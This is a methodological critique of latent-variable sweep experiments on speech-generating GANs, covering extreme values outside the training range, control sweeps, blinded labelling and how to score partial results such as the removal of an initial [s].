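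Beguš concludes that the seven variables probably control the presence of [s] together, while each controls some spectral property of its own. Joint control of [s] is well supported, but the claim about separate spectral properties is more speculative because the differences between variables emerge only at extreme values, usually 4.5 or -4.5. Those differences may result from pushing the network that far, rather than reflect separate roles for the variables in its ordinary outputs.

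His suggestion that z₇₄ mainly controls a spectral property such as skew is also weaker than it looks. The average skew for z₇₄ differs from that for z₁₁ only at p = 0.034, in one of many comparisons, and the difference in how skew changes over the sound is not significant at the 5% level. There is much stronger evidence for a difference in kurtosis (p = 0.0002), but z₅, z₂₆ and z₂₉ differ from z₁₁ in the same direction. It is safer to say that z₇₄ predicts whether [s] is present, and that nobody has yet shown how it affects the sound.

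### Choices for a new study

When labelling outputs for the screen, the number in the rarer group matters more than the total. In a second study, *Local and non-local dependency learning and emergence of rule-like representations*, Beguš (2020) trained the same kind of network on 270 invented words read aloud by one speaker, some of them with a prefix. He needed only 500 labelled outputs, of which 211 had the prefix, nearly as many positive cases as the [s] study got from 3,800.

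This time a single variable, z₁₆, stood out. When he set it to -4.5, all 100 new outputs had the prefix, and when he set it to 4.5, only one did. He attributes the sharper result to less varied recordings. That is plausible, but the two studies also differ in the property tested and the length of training.

Latent variables can be screened without labelling random outputs. Beguš and Zhou used the Q-network to choose their code bits, and *Exploring the encoding of linguistic representations in the Fully-Connected Layer* (2025) compares variables by their connection weights.

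A sweep from -4.5 to 4.5 in steps of 0.5 produces 19 outputs, but only 5 fall inside the training range of -1 to 1. Steps of 1 from the same starting point would put only 2 there. For a claim about how the generator normally behaves, most of the steps should lie inside that range. Sweeping coarsely first and then adding finer steps around the point where the property changes keeps the number of outputs down. Labeling every output to the end of the sweep is better than stopping at the first one without [s], as in the 2020 study, because [s] could reappear later.

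**Number of sets.** The precision of an estimate of how often the effect occurs depends on the number of independent draws, so it improves with more sets. More steps give a smoother curve for each set but add almost nothing to that precision. If [s] disappears in about half of the sets, the 95% margin of error is about 18 percentage points with 29 sets and about 13 with 60. In the prefix study, Beguš used 60 sets of 13 outputs for a sweep of vowel quality and annotated all 780 outputs. For the whale calls, Beguš and colleagues used 2,500 draws, which gives a margin of about 2 points for a share near one half. They chose that number because their estimates had stopped changing, and a second run with new random draws matched the first almost exactly.

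Labeling 2,500 sweeps by hand is impractical, so a detector is the better choice at that scale. A detector also always gives the same answer for the same sound, while a person who labels a trajectory in order can be influenced by what they expect to come next. Shuffling the outputs and hiding their latent values removes most of that bias.

Researchers usually develop detectors for real recordings, and generated speech can fool them. TIMIT does not mark English nasal vowels, so Chen and Elsner trained one classifier to recognise vowels and another to recognise nasal sounds, using consonants as the examples of nasality. They counted a nasal vowel when both gave a positive result. When their sweeps then showed no regular control of nasal vowels, the cause could have been either the generator or the detector.

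Noise is also a problem at extreme latent values, so Beguš and colleagues stopped their sweeps at 12.5, a limit up to which their click detector still gave consistent results. It is sensible to label a few hundred generated outputs by hand, including some from the extremes, and check how often the detector agrees with the labels.

Choosing which sets to keep can cause the most serious problems because it changes what the result means. Beguš doesn't say how many draws without [s] he dropped, so readers can't work out how often the variables control [s] in outputs generally.

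The simplest remedy is to fix the list of random draws before generating anything and to report the results for all of them. If the question concerns only words that contain an [s], the researcher can select draws by their output before the tested variable is moved, but never by what happens during the sweep. At this network's 7% rate, finding 29 such words would take about 400 random outputs, roughly a tenth of the number Beguš had already labelled for the screen.

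## Setting values outside the training range

A single latent variable usually has a small effect inside its training range. Beguš's regression suggests that moving z₁₁ to -1, the end of its range that favours [s], would raise the share of words with [s] from 7% to perhaps 10% or 20%. Setting his seven main variables together within the range produced [s] in only 73 of 100 outputs. A single variable set far enough outside the range can have a larger effect than all seven within it. When he set z₁₁ to -15 and drew the other 99 values at random, 87 of 100 outputs contained [s], and at -25, 96 did.

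Researchers use values outside the training range because they make a weak effect easy to hear. Chen and colleagues had already done this on a smaller scale with images of handwritten digits. They trained two continuous codes on values from -1 to 1 and then swept them from -2 to 2. Beyond the training range, one code kept tilting the digits and the other kept widening them. Beguš argues that a variable's effect also continues outside its training range in speech, so extreme values can reveal the variable's underlying function.

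The z₁₁ runs support this for the direction of the effect but not for its size. Extending the regression in a straight line to -15 predicts [s] in nearly every output, but [s] appeared in 87% of them.

### How one value takes over

The generator's first layer computes weighted sums of the latent values:

$$h_k = b_k + w_{k,1}z_1 + w_{k,2}z_2 + \dots + w_{k,100}z_{100}$$

Suppose all the weights are about the same size, w. The 99 variables that the researcher leaves alone are random, so their terms partly cancel, and their sum is typically about √(99/3) × w, or 5.7w. The tested variable contributes only w when it is set to 1, but 15w when it is set to 15, which is about 2.6 times the typical sum of the others. Real weights vary in size, but the general pattern should hold.

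The later layers don't undo this. Until the last step, each layer keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Once one variable dominates, doubling it therefore roughly doubles every number before the last step, which squeezes the result into a wave between -1 and 1. When the variable is set far enough outside the training range, the sound depends almost entirely on that variable's weights.

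Beguš found this behaviour in a fiwGAN that he trained on eight words. With the bits set to 0 or 2, each of the six words with a clear code of its own appeared in 46% to 61% of the outputs for that code. With all three bits set to 15, all 100 outputs were "dark" and almost identical, even though the 97 noise values differed from one output to the next.

Beguš interprets such outputs as prototypes that show how the network represents each word. A more modest reading, based on the arithmetic, is that they are the sounds the generator makes when the noise variables no longer matter. The code for "suit" is a difficult case for the prototype view. With the code set to 15, 87 of 100 outputs had an [s], a vowel and a [t], but the vowel was not the one in "suit". Beguš suggests that the network produces a more central vowel because speakers vary so much in how they pronounce the vowel in "suit".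 If 100 outputs are nearly identical, they are also closer to one observation than to 100.

### The code that mostly said "water"

Beguš used a milder value for a ciwGAN trained on five words, setting the active entry of the one-hot code to 2 instead of 1. He generated 100 outputs per code, using the same 100 draws of the noise values for each. A phonetically trained English speaker who did not know the details of the experiment transcribed the outputs.

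| Word assigned to the code | Most frequent output | Second most frequent | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| rag | rag, 98 | none | 2 |
| water | water, 84 | oily, 10 | 6 |
| suit | suit, 72 | year, 21 | 7 |
| year | year, 70 | suit, 12 | 18 |
| oily | water, 61 | oily, 26 | 13 |

Beguš normally assigns each code the word it produces most. The last row is an exception, since the code assigned to "oily" produced "water" more than twice as often. Two codes produced "water" more than any other word, so he assigned it to the one that produced it more often. He assigned "oily" to the other because no code produced that word more often.

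If every word has exactly one code, this assignment is the right choice, because swapping the two words would match 71 of the 200 outputs to their assigned word instead of 110. But the experiment should also establish whether the network gives each word its own code. Training doesn't require this, since two codes could both produce "water" if the Q-network could tell the two versions apart in some other way. In a ten-word network that Beguš tested in the same way, "rag" had no clear code. The one leftover code produced "rag" once in 100 outputs, and 63 of its outputs matched none of the ten words.

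Beguš also cites the effect of further training. After 19,244 steps instead of 8,011, the disputed code produced "oily" in 37 of 100 outputs, up from 26, and "water" in 48. The increase is in the right direction but could plausibly be chance, and "water" was still more common.

His last evidence comes from the eight-word fiwGAN, where the code (0, 2, 0) produced "like" and "water" about equally often, and (0, 15, 0) produced "water", the word he had assigned to the code, every time. This is some evidence for the method in general, but it can't show what a particular code stands for in a different network with a different kind of code.

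The five-word counts support the weaker claim that the disputed code produces "oily" more often than the other codes do. It produced the word 26 times, another code produced it 10 times, and the other three never did. These counts don't establish that "oily" is the code's underlying word. They also all come from a value of 2, so they don't show how often any of the codes produces its word at 1, the value the generator received in training. Running the same noise draws at 1 would have shown this.

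### What the extremes cost

When Beguš set z₁₁ to -25, the noise reached the maximum amplitude in all 100 outputs, four of which had no [s]. A wave that reaches its limit has flattened peaks, which add energy at frequencies the sound would not otherwise contain. This makes measures such as the centre of gravity unreliable. Loudness also cannot increase further.

The extreme value that works best depends on the variable and the network. For example, the clearest [s] for z₁₄ came at about 2.5 rather than 4.5. In a fiwGAN that Beguš trained on all the words in TIMIT, values far outside the training range made the output unintelligible, so he set the active bits to 1 or 1.1.

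Extreme values can also make a variable look more important than it is. The low-ranked variables z₄₁ and z₉₈ produced an [s] at 4.5 or -4.5, but the [s] disappeared when they were returned to the training range. Beguš set these variables aside because the network had probably not encoded the [s] in training, and it might be a by-product of some other property.

Training adjusts the generator's weights only in response to sounds made from values inside the range, so the output when z₄₁ is 4.5 never affected them. If each of 100 variables can dominate the output when set far outside the range in either direction, there are up to 200 such sounds, and it would be surprising if none of them resembled a hiss by chance.

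Only the regression, which used outputs from inside the training range, distinguished z₄₁ and z₉₈ from the seven main variables. The sweep did not, because the [s] had usually disappeared by about the same point with the main variables too.

In a 2026 study of whale calls, Beguš and colleagues gave a newer defence of extreme values. Between -1 and 1, several bits affected the number of clicks. Beyond that range, up to 12.5, the effects of all but one bit levelled off, and they concluded that the other bits had lost their secondary effects. They may be right, but a variable that dominates the network produces an almost fixed sound, so nearly any measurement should level off eventually, whatever the variable did in training. The bit whose effect kept growing is therefore better evidence than the bits whose effects levelled off.

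### Codes have almost no inside

During training, each bit of a fiwGAN's code is always exactly 0 or 1, so the generator never receives intermediate values such as 0.5, just as it never receives 2. In a sweep from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, the three middle values are therefore new to the network. So is -1, which Beguš and colleagues use as one of their baselines.

One-hot codes are even more restrictive. A ciwGAN with five code variables is trained on only five different codes. These do not include the all-zero code or any code with two non-zero entries, such as (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) or (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0). If a researcher fades from one word to another by lowering one entry while raising the other, only the first and last outputs come from codes used in training.

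Outputs at intermediate values still show how the network interpolates between 0 and 1. But if [s] fades smoothly as a bit moves from 1 to 0, that doesn't show that the generator treats [s] as a matter of degree, because training never included values between the two. The direct test of a bit is to compare the outputs at 0 and 1.

Larger values don't help with a code of all zeros, because multiplying it by any number leaves it unchanged. Beguš could not link (0, 0, 0) to any word in the eight-word fiwGAN, and he recommends using one word fewer than the bits allow.

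### Gaussian latent spaces and improbable lengths

Many generative models, including most variational autoencoders, draw their latent values from a normal (Gaussian) distribution. It has no edges, so no value is strictly out of range, although one beyond 4.5 in either direction turns up only about seven times in a million draws. The problem is the length of the whole list of values, treated as a vector: the square root of the sum of their squares. White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, points out that with 100 standard normal variables nearly every vector has a length close to 10, with a standard deviation below 1. Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Latent Geometry for Spherical Flow Matching in Image Generation*, give the general bound for d variables:

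$$P\left(\left|\,\|z\| - \sqrt{d}\,\right| > t\right) \le 2e^{-ct^2}$$

Here c is a constant that doesn't depend on d. The typical length grows with the number of variables, but the spread around it does not.

White is mainly concerned with straight-line interpolation between two random vectors. The midpoint has a length of about 7, more than four standard deviations below the typical length, and *Semantic Interpolation in Implicit Models* (2017) notes that a generator has had little training in such regions. Setting one variable to a large value instead makes the vector too long. If the tested variable equals t and the other 99 are typical, the length is about √(99 + t²).

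*Optimal transport maps for distribution preserving operations on latent spaces* (2017) shows that latent vectors also have a typical length when their values are drawn independently and uniformly between -1 and 1. For WaveGAN's 100 latent variables, this length is about 5.8, with a standard deviation of about 0.26.

| Value of the tested variable | Gaussian: length | Standard deviations above average | Uniform: length | Standard deviations above average |
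|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 0 | 5.8 | 0.2 |
| 4.5 | 10.9 | 1.3 | 7.3 | 6 |
| 15 | 18.0 | 11 | 16.1 | 40 |
| 25 | 26.9 | 24 | 25.7 | 77 |

In a Gaussian space, 4.5 is a very rare value for one variable, but the vector's length stays fairly ordinary. Setting the variable to 15 gives a length that effectively never occurs in training. In WaveGAN, the length is already abnormal at 4.5.

A researcher could restore the vector's usual length by shrinking the other values. In the Gaussian case, when the tested variable is 4.5, each would shrink by about 10%. But then the other values are no longer fixed, so a change in the sound could come from them. A vector can also have the usual length and still look like no random draw. For example, a vector with one value of 10 and 99 zeros has a length of exactly 10. *Linear combinations of latents in generative models* (2024) makes a similar point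 about images, where a likely length doesn't guarantee a plausible result.

Length may matter less than we would expect from these numbers. Meral and colleagues swapped the lengths of latent vectors between images of the same class, and the decoded images barely changed. Swapping the directions changed them about as much as replacing the vectors entirely. All the lengths came from real images, though, so we can't tell from this experiment what happens at two or three times the normal length.

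### A procedure for using extreme values

1. Write down what the generator received in training. For uniform noise this is an interval, for bits it is 0 and 1, and for a one-hot code it is a short list of vectors. For a Gaussian space, choose an interval that contains most draws, such as -2 to 2, and report the vector's length as well.

2. Measure the effect inside the range first, on random sets, and report it separately. It will often be small. To have a good chance of telling a 5% share of [s] from a 10% share, a researcher needs about 430 outputs at each of two values. For some acoustic properties, Beguš and colleagues report one estimate for their whole sweep and another for the part above 1. That helps, but about 18 of their 22 values lie above 1, so neither estimate isolates the effect inside the range.

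3. Move outwards in small steps and check that the effect keeps the same direction across the boundary. Push a few low-ranked variables equally far, to see how often an extreme value produces the target property by accident.

4. At each step, record how many outputs a listener can transcribe, how many reach the maximum amplitude, and how much they still vary with the noise. State the value at which any of these breaks down, and don't use acoustic measurements from beyond it.

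5. Never rest a claim about what the generator learned on outside values alone. If [s] appears only at 4.5, the most a researcher can say is that the variable can force an [s] out of the network.

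## A worked example: removing an initial [s] from generated words

To choose which bits to sweep, Beguš and Zhou ran human recordings through the Q-network and used the codes it returned to predict which bits control [s] in the generator. Transcripts of the recordings show which words begin with [s], so Beguš and Zhou did not need to label any generated sounds.

The network is a fiwGAN trained for 61,707 steps on words from LibriSpeech. The training set leaves out the 78 most common words, which occur up to 224,173 times each, and uses the next 508, which have between 571 and 5,113 recordings each. The code has nine bits, which gives 512 possible codes, four more than the number of words.

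### The prediction

Beguš and Zhou gave the Q-network 10,914 held-out recordings of the same 508 words, then regressed the presence of an initial [s] on the nine bits of the codes it returned. Three bits, φ₂, φ₃ and φ₅, were much more strongly associated with [s] than the others, and [s] went with a value of 0 in each.

A second regression used the three bits together as a single predictor. An initial [s] occurred in 47.9% of the words classified with all three bits at 0, and in 5.0% of the words classified with all three at 1. The second group probably includes every word in which the bits were not all 0. The margins of error imply about 740 recordings in the first group and roughly 9,000 in the second, which is far too many for a group in which all three bits are 1.

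If so, about 8% of all the recordings begin with [s]. Having all three bits at 0 is a strong sign of [s], but only about four in ten of the recordings that begin with [s] have that code.

In a small network, the pattern could be a coincidence. In the eight-word fiwGAN from 2020, one bit had the same value in the codes for "ask", "greasy", "suit" and "dark", all of which often contain [s]-like noise. Beguš put the probability of such a match at about 8.6% and accepted that it might be due to chance. With 508 words, chance is a much poorer explanation. There are 672 ways to pick three of the nine bits and fix their values, and each leaves a block of 64 codes. If the roughly 54 words that begin with [s] had random codes, the probability that any of these blocks would hold 17 or more of them, about a quarter of the block, would be below 5%. The observed share is nearly half.

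Beguš and Zhou also plotted which words the Q-network assigned to four of the codes. Counting the words in those plots gives more detail.

| Code | φ₂, φ₃, φ₅ | Most common word | Different words | Words beginning with [s] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100000001 | 0, 0, 0 | still | 57 | 30 |
| 110100001 | 1, 0, 0 | mister | 13 | 0 |
| 110110001 | 1, 0, 1 | himself | 38 | 0 |
| 011001110 | 1, 1, 0 | well | 91 | 3 |

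The counts fit the prediction, although four hand-picked codes are not a representative sample. The three bits may represent noise at the start of a word, of which [s] is the clearest example, rather than [s] specifically. Of the 27 words under the first code that don't begin with [s], 14 begin with another noisy consonant, as in "ship", "church", "think" and "take".

### Why three bits would be enough

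Beguš and Zhou argue that three bits would be an efficient way to mark [s]. Fixing k of the nine bits leaves 2^(9-k) codes. If every word that begins with [s] is to have its own code, then

$$2^{9-k} \ge 54 \quad\Rightarrow\quad k \le 3$$

Fixing three bits leaves 64 codes, enough for the 54 words with ten to spare. Fixing four would leave only 32.

The arithmetic is right, but the trained network does not assign codes this neatly. If each word had its own code and the [s]-words filled their block first, the block would have room for at most about ten other words, and at least 84% of its words would begin with [s]. Of the recordings in the block, only 47.9% did. Words also shared codes. Recordings of 30 of the roughly 54 [s]-words were assigned the same code, 100000001.

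Training doesn't directly reward this kind of efficiency either. In 2020, Beguš gave a better reason to expect shared bits. The generator could in principle tie its code to any acoustic property, but some properties would be harder for the Q-network to recover than others, and a loud hiss at the start of a word should be among the easiest.

### The test on the generator

Setting φ₂, φ₃ and φ₅ to 0 should favour an initial [s], and raising them should remove it. To test this prediction, Beguš and Zhou drew random values for the other six bits and the noise variables, held them fixed, and moved the three bits together from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.2, which gives 16 outputs. They did this for 20 random draws, producing 320 outputs.

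In 11 of the 20 sets (55%), the word began with [s] when the bits were at 0, and the [s] disappeared as the bits' values increased. In about eight of those 11, the only major change in the word was from [s] to another consonant.

The published example shows the first 0.3 seconds of five outputs from one set, with the bits at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The waveform at 0 opens with a dense band of frication noise. The band shrinks from one output to the next, while the rest of the waveform stays largely the same. Beguš and Zhou mark an [s] in three of the five outputs, evidently those at 0, 0.2 and 0.4. A listener would hear the opening hiss get quieter and then give way to a different consonant.

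*The perceptual significance of high-frequency energy in the human voice* puts the peaks of [s] between about 3 and 8 kHz and those of "sh" between 1 and 3 kHz. If the dark patch in the [s] range of a spectrogram fades without moving, the [s] is getting weaker. If the patch moves down in frequency, the [s] is turning into "sh", and the bits control the type of hiss rather than its presence.

In this example the [s] is gone before the bits reach 1, so comparing the two training values, 0 and 1, would also have shown the effect. Beguš and Zhou don't say where the [s] disappeared in the other ten sets. Ten of the 16 steps lie above 1. If some of the [s] sounds lasted until the bits reached 2 or 3, fewer than 11 sets show that the bits remove [s] at values the generator was trained on.

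### The other nine sets

Beguš and Zhou report nothing about the nine sets outside the 11. Some may never have had an [s] to remove. Others may have kept their [s] even when the bits reached 3, which would mean the prediction failed. In others, an [s] may have appeared as the bits rose, which would be even stronger evidence against the prediction.

Slightly under half of the human recordings that the Q-network assigns 0 for all three bits begin with [s]. If the generator's outputs follow the same proportion, about ten of the 20 sets would have begun with [s], and 11 did lose one. So most of the other nine probably never had one. This is a guess, and a list of the 20 outputs at 0 and at 3 would show whether it is right.

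### What would happen with other bits

The disappearance of [s] is weaker evidence than it looks. Training rewards the generator for making different codes sound different, and in this network different codes tend to give different words. About one in ten of the 508 words begins with [s], so if changing any three bits replaced one word with another at random, an initial [s] would disappear about nine times out of ten.

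Two other parts of the result are harder to explain this way. At least 11 of the 20 sets began with [s] when the bits were at 0, although only about two would have if the bits had no connection with [s]. In about eight sets, most of the word survived, which we would not expect from a random replacement.

Still, the experiment needs a control in which three other bits move equally far, and Beguš and Zhou report none. The natural design would start from the same outputs, with φ₂, φ₃ and φ₅ at 0, and move three of the other six bits from their drawn values. If φ₂, φ₃ and φ₅ are specific to [s], the control should often change the rest of the word without removing the [s]. If the [s] disappears just as often, the three bits have no special role in removing it. There are 20 ways to choose three bits from six, so each of the 20 sets could have a different control.

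Such a control has proved useful in recent work on language models. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, shifted a model's internal activations to change how it classified things, for example to make it place Paris in Germany instead of France. In Llama 3.1 8B, the shifts succeeded 56% of the time. When they replaced each shift with one of the same size in a random direction, the success rate fell to 0.14%, so the size of the disturbance alone cannot explain the effect.

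The control for the speech network would probably give a less dramatic contrast, because every bit of a fiwGAN's code is trained to have an audible effect, whereas a random direction among thousands of activations is unlikely to do anything in particular. The score to compare is therefore how often [s] remains, not how often the output changes.

### Three bits moved at once

Because φ₂, φ₃ and φ₅ always had the same value, the sweep can't show what any one of them does. One bit might remove the [s] by itself while the other two have no effect on it, or removing the [s] might require changing at least two bits. One of the three might even strengthen [s] in some words but be outweighed by the other two. None of these possibilities is far-fetched, since Chen and Elsner found that several latent variables can act together on one phonetic feature.

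The plots of the Q-network's codes suggest that the three bits are not interchangeable. Recordings of "still" received 26 different codes. φ₂ was 0 in all 26, but φ₃ was 1 in five and φ₅ was 1 in nine. One word isn't enough evidence to be sure, but I would test φ₂ first.

A better design would be to generate all eight combinations of the three bits, with each bit set to 0 or 1, for each of the 20 draws. This would take 160 outputs, half the number in the sweep, and use only combinations that the generator received in training. A researcher could then measure the effect of each bit alone and see whether it depends on the other two.

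Beguš wrote on his website, in *A paper accepted at Interspeech 2022*, that "individual bits" encode information about parts of words, "tested with a causal technique". For this network, the technique was used to test a group of three bits. In their 2026 sperm whale study, Beguš and colleagues changed single bits, with the other bits at 0.

### Who did the labelling

Beguš and Zhou labelled the 20 sets themselves because, they wrote, the presence of [s] is "a highly salient feature". They had paid a phonetician who was not an author to label 1,600 outputs from smaller networks in the same paper.

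They knew what the bits were supposed to do. *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences* describes observer bias, in which a researcher's beliefs influence the outcome they record, and recommends hiding which treatment each subject received. In medicine, *The impact of blinding on trial results* pooled three studies that compared blinded and unblinded assessments of yes-or-no outcomes within the same trials, and concluded that unblinded assessors probably lead trials to overestimate benefits.

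Generated [s] is not always clear, even though [s] is easier to recognise than most speech sounds. For the eight-word network of 2020, Beguš accepted transcriptions of "ask" with an "f" in place of the "s", because the [s]-like noise in those outputs could be heard as either sound. The sampling rate may add to the problem. The noise of [f] peaks at around 8 to 9 kHz, and audio with 16,000 samples a second cannot carry frequencies above 8 kHz, so the generator cannot reproduce much of what distinguishes [f] from [s].

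Even so, the count of 11 is probably close to right. The count of "approximately 8" is more doubtful because it depends on what the authors considered a major change, which they don't define. They also report no measurements of pitch, vowel quality or duration. Someone who expects only the first consonant to change could easily miss a small shift in the vowel. A blinded listener could check both counts in an afternoon.

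### What the agreement between the networks supports

The Q-network's codes for human recordings linked three bits to [s], and changing those bits in the generator affected [s] in the predicted direction. These two results are not independent evidence, because the Q-network learned about [s] only from the generator's outputs, and training pushes both networks towards the same use of the code. If the three bits had been unrelated to [s] in the generator, it would have been hard to explain how the Q-network came to associate them with it.

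The Q-network's codes for human words were good enough to pick out three of the nine bits, and the sweep showed that the choice was sensible. Training did not guarantee that the association would carry over to human speech, because the Q-network could have learned to recover the code from an artefact found only in synthetic sound. The result is good evidence that the generator's [s] shares features with a human [s] that the Q-network uses. It also supports using the method to find bits worth sweeping when labelled recordings are plentiful and labelled outputs are not.

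Beguš and Zhou go further and conclude that [s] is "causally represented with the same code" in both networks. For the Q-network, their evidence is a correlation across recordings that also differ in many other ways. An easy experiment would be to replace the [s] in recordings of "still" with silence and see whether φ₂, φ₃ and φ₅ change from 0 to 1. Silencing an equally long stretch at the end of the original recordings instead would show whether any change came from the missing [s] or from the editing.

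## Scoring results that are only partly clean

In Beguš and Zhou's [s] sweep, the [s] disappeared in 11 of 20 sets, and in about 8 of those little else changed. The success rate could be given as 55% (11 of 20), about 40% (8 of 20) or about 73% (8 of 11). Readers can check such a figure only if the researcher puts every set into a category and fixes the categories before listening to anything.

### Five outcomes

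For a variable that is supposed to remove a property, five categories are enough.

| Outcome | What happens in the set | Sets in the [s] sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Clean change | [s] disappears, with no other major change | about 8 |
| Change with side effects | [s] disappears and something else changes too | about 3 |
| Absent at the start | There is no [s] when the bits are at 0 | not reported |
| Present but unchanged | [s] is there at the start and at the end | not reported |
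| Unintelligible | A listener can't tell whether there is an [s] | not reported |

The last three rows add up to nine sets. The researcher should note any [s] that appears later in a set that began without one, because that is an effect in the wrong direction.

"Major" also needs a definition. It could mean any change after the first consonant that a listener would transcribe differently, or a change in pitch or length above a stated size. Changes that English requires don't count as side effects. Unintelligible sets should stay in the total, since dropping them would favour a variable that often makes the word unrecognisable.

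### Three percentages from the same sets

| Question | Count | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does moving the bits remove [s] from a random output? | 11 of 20 | 55% | 34% to 74% |
| How often does it remove [s] and leave the rest alone? | about 8 of 20 | 40% | 22% to 61% |
| When [s] disappears, how often does the rest survive? | about 8 of 11 | 73% | 43% to 90% |

The 40% is the relevant figure for someone who wants to use the bits as a switch for [s]. The 73% measures selectivity regardless of how often the bits work, so a variable that removed [s] from only one set in 20 would score 100% if it did so cleanly each time.

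These are Wilson intervals. If the true rate is p, the share observed in n sets typically differs from p by about √(p(1-p)/n). The interval contains every p for which the observed share p̂ would be unsurprising:

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The simpler textbook interval replaces p with p̂ under the square root, which works badly for small counts. With 11 successes in 11 sets, it runs from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 74% to 100%.

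Beguš and Zhou write that the change was clean in the majority of cases. That is true of their 11 sets, but the interval for the underlying rate extends well below half. The interval also assumes that the count of 8 clean sets is exact. If the true count was 7 or 9, the share would be 64% or 82%.

The results don't include the most useful percentage, which is the share of sets that lost the [s] among those that had one to lose. It would be 11 of 11 if the other nine sets never had an [s], and 11 of 20 if all nine had one and kept it.

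All of these figures need a baseline from the control sweep of three other bits. The baseline for the 55% is the share of control sweeps that remove [s], and for the 40% it is the share that remove it cleanly. For the 73%, it is how often the rest of the word stays intact when other bits change. If it stays intact just as often, changing the three chosen bits disturbs the rest of the word no less than changing others does.

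Twenty sets are barely enough for this, because only sets in which the two sweeps give different results help to tell them apart. Suppose the control removed [s] in 5 of the 11 sets where the chosen bits did, and in no others. Six sets would then differ, all in favour of the chosen bits. If both groups of bits were equally good at removing [s], six differences would all favour the same group only about 3% of the time. If the control removed [s] in 7 of the 11, four sets would differ, and they would all favour the same group 12.5% of the time.

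### Ties and near misses

The same paper has a second result that depends on a scoring rule. Beguš and Zhou tested whether the Q-network of the 508-word model gives each word its own code. They drew 20 words at random. For each word, they found the code that its recordings received most often, and then the most common word among all recordings with that code. A word passes if it is that most common word. "Well" passes, for example, with the code 011001110.

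Four of the 20 words passed. Another five tied with at least one competitor for the highest count. The other 11 failed, including one for which all the counts were equal. Beguš and Zhou report a success rate of 20% for the full matches alone and 45% with the five ties included. The Wilson intervals are 8% to 42% and 26% to 66%, respectively.

A tie is weak evidence that a code belongs to a word, so 20% is the better figure to report, but even that may be no better than chance. There were 10,914 test recordings, or about 21 per word and 21 per code. If every word had 21 recordings and the Q-network assigned the 512 codes at random, about a third of the words would receive some code twice, and in roughly two thirds of those cases no other word would receive that code twice. About one word in five would therefore pass by chance.

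The real network uses some codes much more than others, which probably lowers the chance rate. One could estimate that rate by shuffling the codes among the recordings many times and rescoring the same 20 words after each shuffle. Until someone does this, the four matches are poor evidence that words have their own codes. The regression of [s] on the bits, which uses all the recordings, is much better evidence that the codes depend on how words sound.

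The test is too strict in another respect. As Beguš and Zhou point out, the second most common code for "mister" differs from the most common one in a single bit, but the test counts it as a complete miss. A graded test would count the bits that differ between the codes for two recordings of the same word, and compare the average with that for recordings of different words. Two random nine-bit codes differ in 4.5 bits on average.

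### A copied syllable

*Identity-Based Patterns in Deep Convolutional Networks* (Beguš, 2021) reports results for every set in a larger sweep. It tests for reduplication, in which a language copies part of a word to add meaning, as when "pala" becomes "papala". This is a demanding test because the added syllable has to match the word. A network that had only learned to put "pa" or "ta" in front of words would sometimes produce "takala" instead of "kakala".

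Beguš trained a ciwGAN on 996 recordings of invented words by one speaker, some plain and some with the first syllable copied. The recordings had no labels showing which words had a copied syllable. In training, the network's latent code was either (1, 0) or (0, 1). With these values, 22 of 100 outputs had a copied syllable for one code and 60 of 100 for the other. When he replaced the 1 with a 5, the counts were 2 and 87.

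For the sweep, he lowered the first entry from 1.5 to 0 and then raised the second from 0 to 1.5, in steps of 0.125. He labelled all 100 sets of 25 outputs, 2,500 in total. In 55 sets the word was either plain throughout or copied throughout. In the other 45 it changed from plain to copied, and in about 25 of those the copied syllable was the only major difference.

He scored these 25 sets strictly. If "nari" turned into "nunuri", the set failed because the vowel had changed as well. Some of the other 20 sets were near misses of this kind, while others kept little of the original word.

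According to the abstract, the method turns a plain word into a copied one, with no other substantial changes, "in the majority of cases". That majority is 25 of 45 cases, or 56%, with an interval of 41% to 69%. The same 25 are 25% of all the sets, with an interval of 18% to 34%. Both percentages are correct, but a reader of the abstract is likely to assume, wrongly, that the method works cleanly on most words.

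Beguš compares his result with chance. If the network matched plain and copied words at random, a plain word would be paired with its own copy once in 243 tries. A more cautious estimate requires only that the first consonants belong to the same one of five groups, which gives a rate of one in five. The observed 56% is far above both.

This baseline is too easy to beat. The 98 noise variables stay fixed during the sweep, so the two ends of a set should resemble each other more than randomly paired words do, regardless of what the code controls. A better baseline would be to sweep one of the noise variables across a similar range and count how often the word stays the same. The study's stronger evidence is that when the word did change, it so often gained a matching syllable.

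### Measuring how much else changed

Sorting results into categories loses detail, because a set in which the pitch rose slightly too far and a set in which the whole word was replaced both count as changes with side effects. A graded score records how large the side effects were.

Pitch is in hertz and duration in milliseconds, so the effects first need a common scale. The researcher generates a large number of random outputs, measures every property in each, and finds the standard deviation σ of each property. The effect of a sweep on property j is then the average size of the change over N sets, in standard deviations:

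$$e_j = \frac{1}{N\sigma_j}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_j(\text{end}_i) - m_j(\text{start}_i)|$$

The selectivity score is the target's share of all the effects:

$$S = \frac{e_{\text{target}}}{\sum_j e_j}$$

Suppose a sweep changes the strength of [s] by 1.8 standard deviations, pitch by 0.3 and vowel quality by 0.3. The score is 1.8/2.4, or 0.75.

The score depends heavily on which properties are measured. If the researcher hadn't measured the vowel, the score would be 0.86. If they had measured five more properties, each with an effect of 0.3, it would be 0.46. When three formant measurements reflect the same shift in the vowel, that shift is counted three times, and a second measurement of the [s] itself, such as its duration, counts as a side effect. The researcher should therefore fix the list in advance and combine related measurements into one.

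The score also depends on how common the target is. A yes-or-no property that occurs in a share r of random outputs has a standard deviation of √(r(1-r)). Removing [s] completely is therefore a change of 2 standard deviations if half of the outputs contain it, but 3.9 if only 7% do, as in Beguš's "spit" and "pit" network. With two side effects of 0.3 each, the score would be 0.77 in the first case and 0.87 in the second, even though both sweeps did the same thing to each word.

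Finally, the score is a ratio, so it doesn't show how large the effects are. Effects of 0.18, 0.03 and 0.03 also give 0.75, but a variable that weak is of little use. The individual effects should always appear next to the score.

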